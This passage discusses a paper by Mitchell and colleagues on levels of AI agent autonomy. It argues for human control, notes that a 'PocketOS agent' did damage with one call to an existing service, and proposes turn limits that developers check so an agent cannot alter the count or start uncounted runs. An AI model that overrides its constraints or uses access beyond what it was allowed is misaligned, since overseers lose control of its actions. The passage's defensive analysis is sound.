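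Some researchers think fully autonomous systems could correct for human errors or help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over an AI that could do these things.

A more practical objection concerns where they draw the line. Coding agents routinely write and run new code. Whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on the words "beyond predefined constraints", so the argument is about how good the constraints are. The ability to write code also isn't the only danger, since the PocketOS agent needed only one call to an existing service.

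A hard limit changes the fourth level of the scale, which Mitchell and colleagues illustrate with a loop that runs for as long as the model decides to continue. A turn limit adds a second condition that the model doesn't control. They also call for ways to verify that an agent can't override its constraints. For a turn limit, a developer can start by listing every file, credential and command available to the agent and checking whether any could change the count or start an uncounted run.
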